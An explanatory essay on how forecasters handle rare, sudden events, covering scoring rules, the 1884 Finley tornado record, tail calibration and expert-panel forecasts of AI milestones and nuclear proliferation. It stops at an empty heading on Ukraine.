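# How well forecasters anticipate rare, sudden events, and what that means for jumps in AI capability

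## Forecasting rare events: the basic ideas

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number: a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a 2% chance that two particular countries go to war this year. Governments, investors and public health agencies use such forecasts when they have to act before they know what will happen. Rare events, the ones a sensible person would put at a few percent or less, are the awkward case. History offers few examples to learn from, yet a handful of them can account for most of the deaths or losses in a century. (Statisticians call a distribution of that sort fat-tailed.)

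Experts often prefer to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who has studied forecasting for decades, complained about this at a conference panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026). He said a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, so nobody can hold the forecaster to it. Such vagueness can have serious consequences. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, and wrote that it had "a fair chance". The officer who drafted the report meant "not too good", but President Kennedy allegedly read it as something better, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

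### Base rates and reference classes

Most forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, per year or per opportunity. For example, the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States was about 1 in 3.5 million between 1970 and 2007. The set of past cases used to calculate a base rate is its reference class, and choosing it takes a lot of judgement. A class that began in 2002 would leave out the attacks of September 11, 2001 and give a far lower estimate.

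Some events have no obvious reference class, perhaps because they have never occurred. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that leaves the United States completely defenceless. Mill and Keynes doubted that anyone could sensibly assign a probability to a unique event. The usual reply is that every event is unique in some respect, and whether it has precedents depends on how one defines the class. Working forecasters mostly set this argument aside. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, try several rough reference classes, and then adjust for what is particular to the case.

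### Tournaments, markets and panels

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities on set questions and the organisers score them once the answers are known. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran the best-known series from 2011 to 2015. It paid five university teams to find the best ways of getting forecasts from crowds, on questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Mellers' team, won every year. Thousands of volunteers made forecasts for it, across more than 500 questions. The team called the top 2% of its forecasters each year superforecasters. They kept their advantage from one year to the next, which luck alone would not explain.

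Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe how to find skilled forecasters by recruiting thousands of people, asking them 100 or more questions that will have answers within six to nine months, and keeping the best 2%. The method is sound, but it selects for skill at questions with quick answers.

The organisations whose numbers come up most often are these:

- Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor, sells superforecasters' predictions and runs Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can forecast.
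- Metaculus is an online platform that also takes forecasts from anyone. It publishes a "community prediction", the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones.
- The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting and runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI since June 2025.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of two cents implies a probability of about 2%. Metaculus instead asks people for their probabilities directly and combines them.

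LEAP chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and did not require a record of accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 of them, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists known weaknesses of expert surveys, including the effect of a question's framing, bias in who takes part, and anchoring, in which people's answers are pulled toward the first number they saw. LEAP asks the same people repeatedly, which at least makes it possible to distinguish changes in their views from changes in who was surveyed. In the Delphi method, an older technique, experts revise their answers over several anonymous rounds after seeing feedback from the group.

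Whatever its format, a question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mean very little.

Loose wording can also distort a forecast when it is reported. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked for a different quantity, the share of the panel that would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. The institute reworded its report after critics objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

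### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that things they call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, since someone who always gives the base rate is well calibrated but tells people nothing new. Good forecasters also give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In *Superforecasters*, a white paper for Good Judgment Inc (Karvetski, 2021), superforecasters gave an average of 74% to outcomes that occurred and 12% to outcomes that did not.

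Two formulas turn a single forecast into a score. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given to the event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% always gets 0.25. (Some publications, including Karvetski's, add the squared error for the probability of "no", which doubles every score.) The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

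If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.02² = 0.0004 and the log score is ln 0.98, or about −0.02. Both are nearly perfect. If the event does happen, the Brier score is 0.98² = 0.96 and the log score is ln 0.02, or about −3.9. The table compares this forecast with a bolder one and a more cautious one.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
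|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.6 | −0.22 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | −3.9 | −0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.9 | −0.001 |

If the event happens, forecasts of 2% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score, but the 0.1% forecast gets a much worse log score. A forecast of zero would get a log score of minus infinity, and Metaculus does not accept forecasts below 0.1%.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that, on average, forecasters get their best score by stating what they really believe. Not every rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasts of a die roll by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The chance of a six is about 17%. A forecaster who says so averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. This rule rewards exaggeration, and with rare events it would push everyone's forecasts towards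 zero. Under the log score, the honest forecaster does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

### What people mean by a discontinuity

In arguments about AI and other technologies, "discontinuity" can refer to quite different things, and a forecaster needs different evidence for each.

A trend break occurs when a measured quantity departs from its earlier path by far more than its usual variation. The research group AI Impacts expresses the size of a break in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Using this method, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds that nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy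 released per weight of explosive.

Breaks on that scale occur, but rarely. Across 38 technological trends, the group found ten events that caused a clear jump of a century or more of progress. The group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats the rates it found as a loose upper bound.

Whether a development counts as a break from the trend, and how large a break, also depends on which curve one fits to the past data. The SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, with the growth rate itself rising.

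A threshold event is a yes-or-no event that occurs when some quantity passes a set level, though the quantity itself may change smoothly. A familiar example is the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The change looked sudden to the public, but AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs on a Swedish list between 1984 and 2018.

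Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed largely means estimating a speed, and small errors in speed become large errors in dates. One LEAP question asked when an AI model would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short. Closing that gap would take about ten months if the horizon doubles every four months, but nearly two and a half years if it doubles once a year. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

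Other events, such as the invasion of one country by another or the proof of a particular theorem, are one-offs with no past trend to extend. The forecaster has to rely on base rates from loosely similar cases and on whatever is known about the case at hand, which may include warning signs such as troops near a border or a partial result.

### Ways to miss

Forecasters can be surprised by an event because they gave it a low probability or because nobody asked about it. The first failure is the most obvious and is embarrassing, but it leaves a record that others can score and learn from.

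Arguably, a worse failure is that nobody asks about the event at all. This happens partly because of how tournaments choose questions. IARPA wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones, so it used questions about events that experts judged between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, give an example of a question too easy to be worth asking: whether more than 100 million people would die in a nuclear war tomorrow. Leaving out such questions suited IARPA's purposes, but it means the tournaments' results provide little evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting events with a 2% chance. Forecasters' scores also don't suffer when an event occurs that no question covered.

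The remaining failure is to predict the right event at the wrong time. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel was right about the direction and roughly right about the level, but most of the progress it had expected over eight months had already happened. On a yes-or-no question with a deadline, a timing error like this can score as badly as not expecting the event at all. If the question asks for a range of dates, the scoring can give some credit for being close.

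### When a 2% event happens

A forecaster who gave an event a 2% chance was not necessarily wrong if it happened, because 2% events should happen sometimes. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 2% to each of fifty unrelated events should expect about one of them to occur, and has a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

The surprise is still evidence. Suppose a rival forecaster had said 20%. The event was ten times as probable under the rival's forecast, so it should shift the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of ten in the rival's favor. Someone who had trusted the 2% figure over the rival's by nine to one should now slightly favor the rival's. The log score measures the same thing, since the gap of about 2.3 between the two forecasts in the table is the natural logarithm of ten. Without a rival forecast for comparison, though, a single outcome isn't enough to tell whether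 the forecast was bad or the forecaster was unlucky.

Several surprises are stronger evidence of overconfidence than one. If a forecaster gave each of the fifty events a 2% chance and five of them happen, the forecaster was either very unlucky or too confident. The chance of five or more happening is about 0.3% if the 2% figures are right and the events are independent. But if five AI milestones all arrive early because one new training method worked, they are not independent, and are closer to one surprise than to five.

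Real forecasts do show this kind of overconfidence. Karvetski looked at near-zero predictions that ordinary members of Good Judgment Open made on 108 questions. These predictions averaged 0.4%, but the outcomes happened about 6.5% of the time, roughly sixteen times as often. Superforecasters showed no such pattern on the same questions. The study comes from the company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, and many of the predictions concerned the same few events, so the exact ratio may not be reliable. Still, a gap that wide is a good reason not to take ordinary forecasters literally when they call an event almost impossible.

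## The tornado forecasts of 1884: why rare-event forecasts are hard to score

From March to May 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts twice a day. He predicted whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States would favour tornadoes over the next eight hours (sometimes 16). In results published that July, he reported that more than 94% of his forecasts had been correct in each month.

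Finley never pooled his figures into one table. Allan Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, did it for him:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's printed rows add up to these numbers, except for one row total that he got wrong and Murphy corrected. Finley's forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%.

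Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Finley scored lower because of his 100 warnings. Compared with never warning, his 28 hits each added a correct forecast and his 72 false alarms each removed one, which left him 44 behind. On this measure, a forecaster beats "never" only if more than half of their warnings come true. Finley managed that in one part of his record, the eight-hour forecasts for May, when he had eight hits and two false alarms.

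A forecaster can also raise this score by throwing information away. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin before each warning and issued it only on heads. He would have had about 14 hits and 37 false alarms. His accuracy would have risen to 97.4%, although he would have missed nearly three-quarters of the tornadoes instead of just under half.

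The data had problems too. Finley counted a warning as correct only if the path of a funnel cloud lay clearly inside the district, and he thought his 800 or so reporting stations were too few for the territory. Some of the 72 false alarms were probably correct warnings of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### What the critics proposed

Gilbert first suggested ignoring the 2,680 easy cases. He divided the hits by all the occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.23. He then allowed for luck. If Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, he could have expected 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Subtracting 1.8 from the top and bottom of the fraction lowers the result to 0.22.

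That November, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined a forecaster who is infallible some of the time and guesses at random the rest, and asked what mixture would produce Finley's results. The infallible share is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52. Random guessing adds equally to both rates, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, published two more measures. Murphy shows that the first equals Peirce's number multiplied by the difference between how often tornadoes followed a warning (28%) and how often they followed an all-clear (0.9%). The second is Finley's percentage with the successes expected by chance taken out. Doolittle did not claim that the second measure had "any scientific value", but meteorologists still use it, and it is now named after someone else.

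| Measure | Finley | "Never a tornado" | Usual name today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.966 | 0.982 | Accuracy |
| Gilbert's first | 0.228 | 0 | Threat score, critical success index |
| Gilbert's second | 0.216 | 0 | Gilbert skill score |
| Peirce's | 0.523 | 0 | True skill statistic |
| Doolittle's first | 0.142 | undefined | Squared correlation |
| Doolittle's second | 0.355 | 0 | Heidke skill score |

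None of the new measures gives any credit for always forecasting "no tornado". They give Finley's forecasts very different scores because they measure different things. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought no single number was enough, and preferred to print a table of what weather followed each kind of forecast. I think this is the most informative of the replies, since it shows directly that tornadoes were about 33 times as common after Finley's warnings as after his forecasts of no tornado.

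Stephenson prefers the odds ratio, which medical researchers use to compare treatments. The odds that Finley had issued a warning were 28 to 23 when a tornado came and 72 to 2,680 when none did, and the first figure is about 45 times the second. By that standard he had real skill. (The ratio is easy to misread. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, explains it as 45-to-1 odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit, but 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms.)

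### Two forecasters and a 1% event

Finley had to forecast yes or no. A proper scoring rule removes his main difficulty for forecasters who give probabilities, but it rewards honest forecasts only on average. When events are rare, that advantage can take a very long time to show up in the scores.

Suppose a tournament has 50 independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 1%. One forecaster correctly says 1% every time, while a rival says 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of ten.

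| | Says 1% | Says 0.1% | Who gains, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.9801 | 0.9980 | 1% forecaster, 0.0179 |
| Brier, no event | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.1% forecaster, 0.000099 |
| Log, event happens | −4.605 | −6.908 | 1% forecaster, 2.303 |
| Log, no event | −0.0101 | −0.0010 | 0.1% forecaster, 0.0090 |

The chance that none of the 50 events happens is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. When nothing happens, the worse forecaster wins under both scores.

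Adding questions helps, but slowly. Under the Brier score, the better forecaster gains as much on one event as they lose on about 181 questions where nothing happens. With 200 questions, they therefore need at least two events to be ahead, and there is a 40% chance of fewer than two.

How many questions would settle the matter? The expected gap between the two Brier scores is 0.01 × 0.0179 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081 per question. The gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.00179, about 22 times as large. Over *n* questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.00179/√*n*. The expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, when

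*n* = (1.96 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)² ≈ 1,900.

With 1,900 questions, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of a statistically significant lead. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 3,800 questions. The Good Judgment Project's 500 or so questions would have been far too few.

The log score does better because it penalizes the 0.1% forecast much more heavily when an event occurs. One event offsets about 254 questions without one. The expected gap is 0.0141 per question and the standard deviation is 0.230, so reaching the same cut-off takes about 1,030 questions. After 200 questions, the worse forecaster leads only if no event has occurred, which has a 13% chance. But if no event occurs in the first 50 questions, no score helps with those questions.

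These figures also assume that the questions are independent. If many concern the same war or epidemic, a tournament needs more questions.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

Few people wait for 1,900 questions before judging a forecaster. They usually take an interest after a disaster, when they want to know who saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why this is a bad way to choose forecasters. If only disasters count, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Finley was right on 28 of the 51 occasions when a tornado struck, whereas someone who warned every district twice a day all spring would have been right on all 51.

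Forecasters can face severe pressure. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, and three years later a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation. Forecasters predict a number that follows a normal distribution with a variance of 2/3, around a mean that changes from case to case. A perfect forecaster knows each mean and reports it. An "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5, a large error for a number whose overall standard deviation is 1. Across 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, though, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with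 2.12. The ranking also reverses under the log score.

A perfect forecaster can lose on the extreme cases only when outcomes are hard to predict. If the forecasters' information accounts for nearly all the variation, the perfect forecaster wins on those cases too. Economic growth is less predictable than that. The same researchers compared four statistical models of US growth between 1985 and 2011, and a model whose parameters and volatility could change over time scored best overall. When they kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, the simplest model scored best.

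It may seem fairer to keep every case and give the disasters extra weight. Unfortunately, that makes a proper score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, and the organisers multiply the penalty by *w* if the event happens. The expected Brier penalty is

*pw*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

and it is smallest when *q* = *pw*/(*pw* + 1 − *p*). If *w* is 1, the best report is *p*, the honest answer. If *w* is 100 and the forecaster believes 1%, the best report is about 50%. The log score leads to the same formula. Counting only the disasters amounts to giving every other case a weight of zero, and then the best report is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes.

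It is safer to choose cases by what people forecast, as a calibration check does, than by what happened. But when two forecasters compete, they can still manipulate the comparison. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, describes a hypothetical weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only in hours when at least one of them forecasts 20 mm or more. The team behind one system can then forecast exactly 20 mm, without believing it, whenever it expects that number to score better than its rival's forecast. If the agency instead uses only the hours when the rival forecasts 20 mm or more, the rival can forecast 19.9 mm to avoid the comparison.

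Organisers can legitimately emphasise extremes by deciding in advance to give high rainfall thresholds more weight. A full forecast of tomorrow's rainfall implies a probability of exceeding each amount, such as 10 mm or 20 mm. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for all these thresholds. The score stays proper when the high thresholds get more weight, because forecasters are scored on all of them every day, wet or dry. In the simulation, this weighting put the perfect forecaster back in first place.

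The method still needs some extreme outcomes in the sample. If none passes the high threshold, the forecaster who gave the lowest chance of passing it gets the best score, as the 0.1% forecaster did. Lerch and colleagues found that the weighted scores were often no better than the ordinary log score at identifying the better forecast, and sometimes worse.

### Why good scores can hide bad tails

A strictly proper score will eventually expose the 0.1% forecaster on yes-or-no questions. Forecasts of quantities, such as the deaths in a pandemic or the losses in a crash, are harder to score because a forecaster can get the tail, the part of the forecast that covers very large values, badly wrong with almost no effect on the score.

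Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that this is true of every proper score. They mix the true distribution with a small share, λ, of a distribution that has a heavier tail, and use the mixture as a forecast. Far enough out, the heavier tail dominates however small λ is, so the forecast is wrong about the most extreme outcomes. But its expected score is worse than the perfect forecast's by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, which approaches zero as λ shrinks.

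Underestimating the chance of extreme outcomes can have just as little effect on a forecaster's score, and is more dangerous. Suppose financial losses average one unit. In 999 cases out of 1,000 they follow an exponential distribution, where the chance of a loss above *x* is e⁻ˣ. In the remaining case they follow a heavy-tailed distribution with the same average, where that chance is 1/(1 + *x*)². A forecaster who knows only about the exponential part will put the chance of a loss above 20 units at about 1 in 485 million. The true chance is about 1 in 440,000, roughly 1,100 times as high. This mistake worsens the forecaster's log score by an average of less than 0.0002 per forecast. The gap between the 1% and 0.1% forecasters, which took about a thousand questions to detect, is at least 70 times as large.

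Asking forecasters directly how heavy the tail is does not solve the problem, because no scoring function makes the honest answer the unique best one, as Brehmer and Strokorb also show. Using several proper scores together does not solve it either, according to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025).

The theorem still allows us to test the stated chance of, say, a loss above five units, because whether that happens is a yes-or-no question. But a good average score is very weak evidence about outcomes more extreme than any in the data.

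### Measures designed for rare events

Most of the measures from the 1880s work less well as events become rarer. If tornadoes had been ten times rarer and Finley's hit and false alarm rates had stayed the same, Gilbert's first measure would have fallen from 0.23 to less than 0.04, while Peirce's would not have changed. But in practice hit rates also tend to fall for rarer events, and Peirce's measure then falls towards zero too, even for skilled forecasters.

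Christopher Ferro and David Stephenson proposed a remedy in 2011, the extremal dependence indices. The simpler one compares the logarithms of the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*:

(ln *F* − ln *H*) / (ln *F* + ln *H*).

The index is 1 if the forecaster catches every event and 0 if the warnings are random. Suppose one forecaster has a hit rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and another, who forecasts much rarer events, has rates of 1% and 0.0001%. Peirce's measure is about 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, but the index is 0.5 for both. The index depends only on which power of the hit rate equals the false alarm rate, and in both cases it is the cube.

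Finley's index is 0.72. The index requires yes-or-no warnings, so users of probability forecasts must first choose a level that counts as a warning. It also requires enough events to estimate the hit rate. Finley had 51 tornadoes, so his hit rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the index could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. With five tornadoes, his critics could have learned very little from it.

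Allen and colleagues offer a test for full probability distributions, which they call tail calibration. It starts with a high threshold, for instance 50 mm of rain in a day, and makes two checks:

- **Occurrence.** Add up the chances that the forecaster gave to more than 50 mm, and compare the total with the number of days when it happened. If the chances add up to 20 and there were 40 such days, the forecaster underestimated how often extreme rain occurs.
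- **Severity.** On the days that did pass 50 mm, see where the actual amount fell within the forecaster's distribution for amounts above 50 mm. About half the days should fall above the median of that distribution, a tenth in its top tenth, and so on.

A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. For example, someone who gets the shape of the tail right but gives every extreme event half the probability it should have will pass the severity check but fail the occurrence check. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee passing either check, because errors about extremes hardly show up among all the normal days.

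The formal definition requires both checks to hold as the threshold rises towards the largest possible value, but real data run out long before that. Hannaoui explains in *A Primer on Tail Calibration* that a higher threshold is more relevant to extremes but leaves fewer observations. With 1,000 days of forecasts and a threshold that only 1% of days exceed, about ten days remain for the severity check. Analysts can pool data from several places, as Hannaoui does with flu hospitalisations, but a bad flu season tends to hit many places at once, so the pooled data contain less information than the number of observations suggests.

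Weather services can meet these requirements because they issue thousands of forecasts a year and soon learn the outcomes. Forecasters of wars and pandemics mostly answer one-off questions with a single probability, so their tail calibration usually can't be checked. The most practical check for them is ordinary calibration across many low-probability forecasts, as in Karvetski's study of Good Judgment Open.

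### Prizes and minimum probabilities

A proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. Many contests reward rank instead, with a prize for first place or a title for the top few percent, which changes the best strategy.

In the earlier example of 50 questions, each with a true chance of 1%, an entrant who says 0.1% throughout has a 60% chance of beating everyone else if they all honestly say 1%. But if 200 entrants work this out and all say 0.1%, they tie, and each can expect 0.5% of the prize. One of them could do better by picking a single question and saying 99%. That entrant will probably finish last, but has a 1% chance of winning outright, which is worth twice as much as an equal share. Neither strategy involves any knowledge about the events. Rank-based prizes can therefore push forecasts of rare events too low or much too high, depending on what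 the other entrants do.

Longer contests with less extreme questions reduce the temptation to gamble, since one lucky forecast counts for less. Organisers can also pay forecasters in proportion to their scores, or score them partly by their agreement with other forecasters. Outside tournaments, public attention works like a prize for first place. Lerch and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that the experts who got the most media attention tended to be less accurate.

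The lowest probability that a platform accepts also affects scores. Metaculus' minimum of 0.1% limits the log score's penalty for a miss to −6.9. Without a minimum, a forecaster who gave an event a one-in-a-million chance would score −13.8 if it happened. The limit keeps one mistake from outweighing years of good forecasts, but it also reduces the penalty for extreme overconfidence.

The minimum also makes the forecasts harder to interpret. Someone who believes an event has a 1 in 2,000 chance has to enter the same number as someone who believes the chance is 1 in a million. If a platform asked 1,000 questions about one-in-a-million catastrophes and everyone gave the lowest answer allowed, 0.1%, the forecasts would imply one expected catastrophe, when the true expected number is 0.001. A forecast of 0.1% is therefore best read as "0.1% or less".

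## Intelligence tournaments and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Finley saw 51 tornadoes in three months, which is more practice than anyone who forecasts wars gets. The US intelligence community's tournaments of 2011 to 2015 made up for this by asking mostly about smaller things. Contestants estimated whether the Assad regime in Syria would collapse in 2013, how far apart German and Spanish bond yields would be during the Greek debt crisis, and how many people would die in naval clashes in the South and East China Seas. The answers came quickly, so forecasters soon learned how accurate they had been.

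### What the tournaments measured

Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes how the Good Judgment Project grouped its superforecasters into teams and applied an algorithm to their answers. Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its rivals' over four years and more than 400 questions. The rivals were an official control group, the competing teams and a prediction market whose traders were intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

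If a control group had a Brier score of 0.20, that would match a forecaster who always put 55% on the outcome that occurred. A score 25% lower would match always putting 61% on it, and a score 70% lower would match about 76%.

The project's lead of about 30% over the analysts is the most striking result and also the most disputed. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Oliver lists several possible reasons for it. The project paid its forecasters and used different formulas to combine their answers, and analysts may trust information more because it is secret. Nobody seems to have separated these effects, so the lead is better evidence for the project's whole system than for the judgement of its individual members.

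One common way to improve a crowd's forecast is to move it further from 50%. If several people who know different things all say 70%, their combined knowledge probably justifies a higher number. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) gives 1.55 as the best factor by which to multiply the logarithm of the odds on Metaculus data. This turns 70% into 79%, but it also turns 2% into 0.24%, an eightfold cut in the estimated chance of an event that might be a disaster. A more careful version moves the forecast away from the base rate instead of 50%, which avoids this problem if forecasters know the base rate.

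The tournaments used only questions in the 10% to 90% range, so they could not show whether such methods work on an event with a 2% chance. In a reply to the essayist Nassim Taleb, who had called the research a masquerade, Tetlock and colleagues write that no one has tested whether their selection and training produce teams that can cope with extreme risks. They see good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

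Their own rough figures show how much less reliable warnings become when events are rare. To catch half of all events, a superforecaster must accept false alarms in about 16% of the cases where nothing happens, and an ordinary forecaster in 31%. If 500 of 1,000 possible events occur, the superforecaster gives 250 correct warnings and 80 false ones, which is very useful. If only 10 occur and the two rates stay the same, the superforecaster gives 5 correct warnings and about 158 false ones, so 3% of the warnings come true, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary forecaster. The superforecaster's warnings are still nearly twice as likely to be right, but few governments would mobilise on a warning with a 3% chance of being right.

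### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Another way to get usable data on rare events is to wait. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues took forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 and scored them against events up to 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They judged how likely each of about twenty countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also judged 40 possible changes to national borders through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers counted people as experts if the subject was central to their careers. In 1997, experts also had to have written about it. There were four nuclear experts in 1988, and eleven nuclear experts and nine border experts in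 1997.

These changes are rare in any one year. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear cases changed, or roughly 0.5% per case per year. Over a longer window, such an event becomes likely enough for ordinary scoring to work.

| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed | 12% | 23% |
| Brier, always "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Brier, always the share that changed | 0.10 | 0.17 |
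| Brier, non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier, experts | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts' average forecast, change / no change | 52% / 13% | 41% / 14% |
| Experts' average forecast, change / no change | 72% / 9% | 37% / 14% |

The second benchmark in the table is hard to beat, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how many cases would change, but both groups beat it. The nuclear experts did much better than the non-experts, without predicting proliferation everywhere. Across all three periods, when the experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. The eleven experts in 1997 gave Pakistan an average 58% chance of going nuclear within five years, and it tested its first bombs the next year.

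On questions about borders, specialists in secession and territorial disputes were no more accurate than the other forecasters, though both groups did somewhat better than the benchmarks. I suspect expertise helped less here than on nuclear weapons because the causes of border changes are harder to see. Building a nuclear weapon takes years of work on reactors or centrifuges, which specialists can follow, while a border can change because a government falls.

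The nuclear result rests on very few events. The five "changes" behind the 12% were really three, by India, Pakistan and North Korea, because Pakistan's and North Korea's were counted in both the 1988 and 1997 sets. India and Pakistan also tested within weeks of each other, for closely connected reasons. An expert could therefore have done well in the study by understanding little more than South Asia and North Korea in the 1990s.

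We can also learn little about small probabilities from the study. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points and were instructed to round down to zero if they thought an event was closer to impossible than to 10%, so someone who put the chance at 4% and someone who put it at one in a million both answered zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts put it at 5% within ten years, and the non-experts at 13%. No one did, and the experts got the better Brier score over the periods now complete, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in those first ten years, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73. One war would therefore have reversed the ranking, and we don't know how close one came to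 happening.

Forecasters also had trouble with the way risk builds up. If an event has a probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. A 20% risk over five years therefore becomes 36% over ten and 67% over twenty-five. People who started at 10% or more mostly raised their later answers by less than the formula requires, though the nuclear experts came closest to it. (The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, which isn't always a reasonable thing to believe about a border dispute.)

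Russia and Ukraine were among the 40 border cases. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 changed their border well before the 25 years were up. But a 25-year forecast doesn't specify the year of a change, and by late 2021 governments needed to know the month in which Russia might invade.

### Ukraine, December 2021 to February 2022

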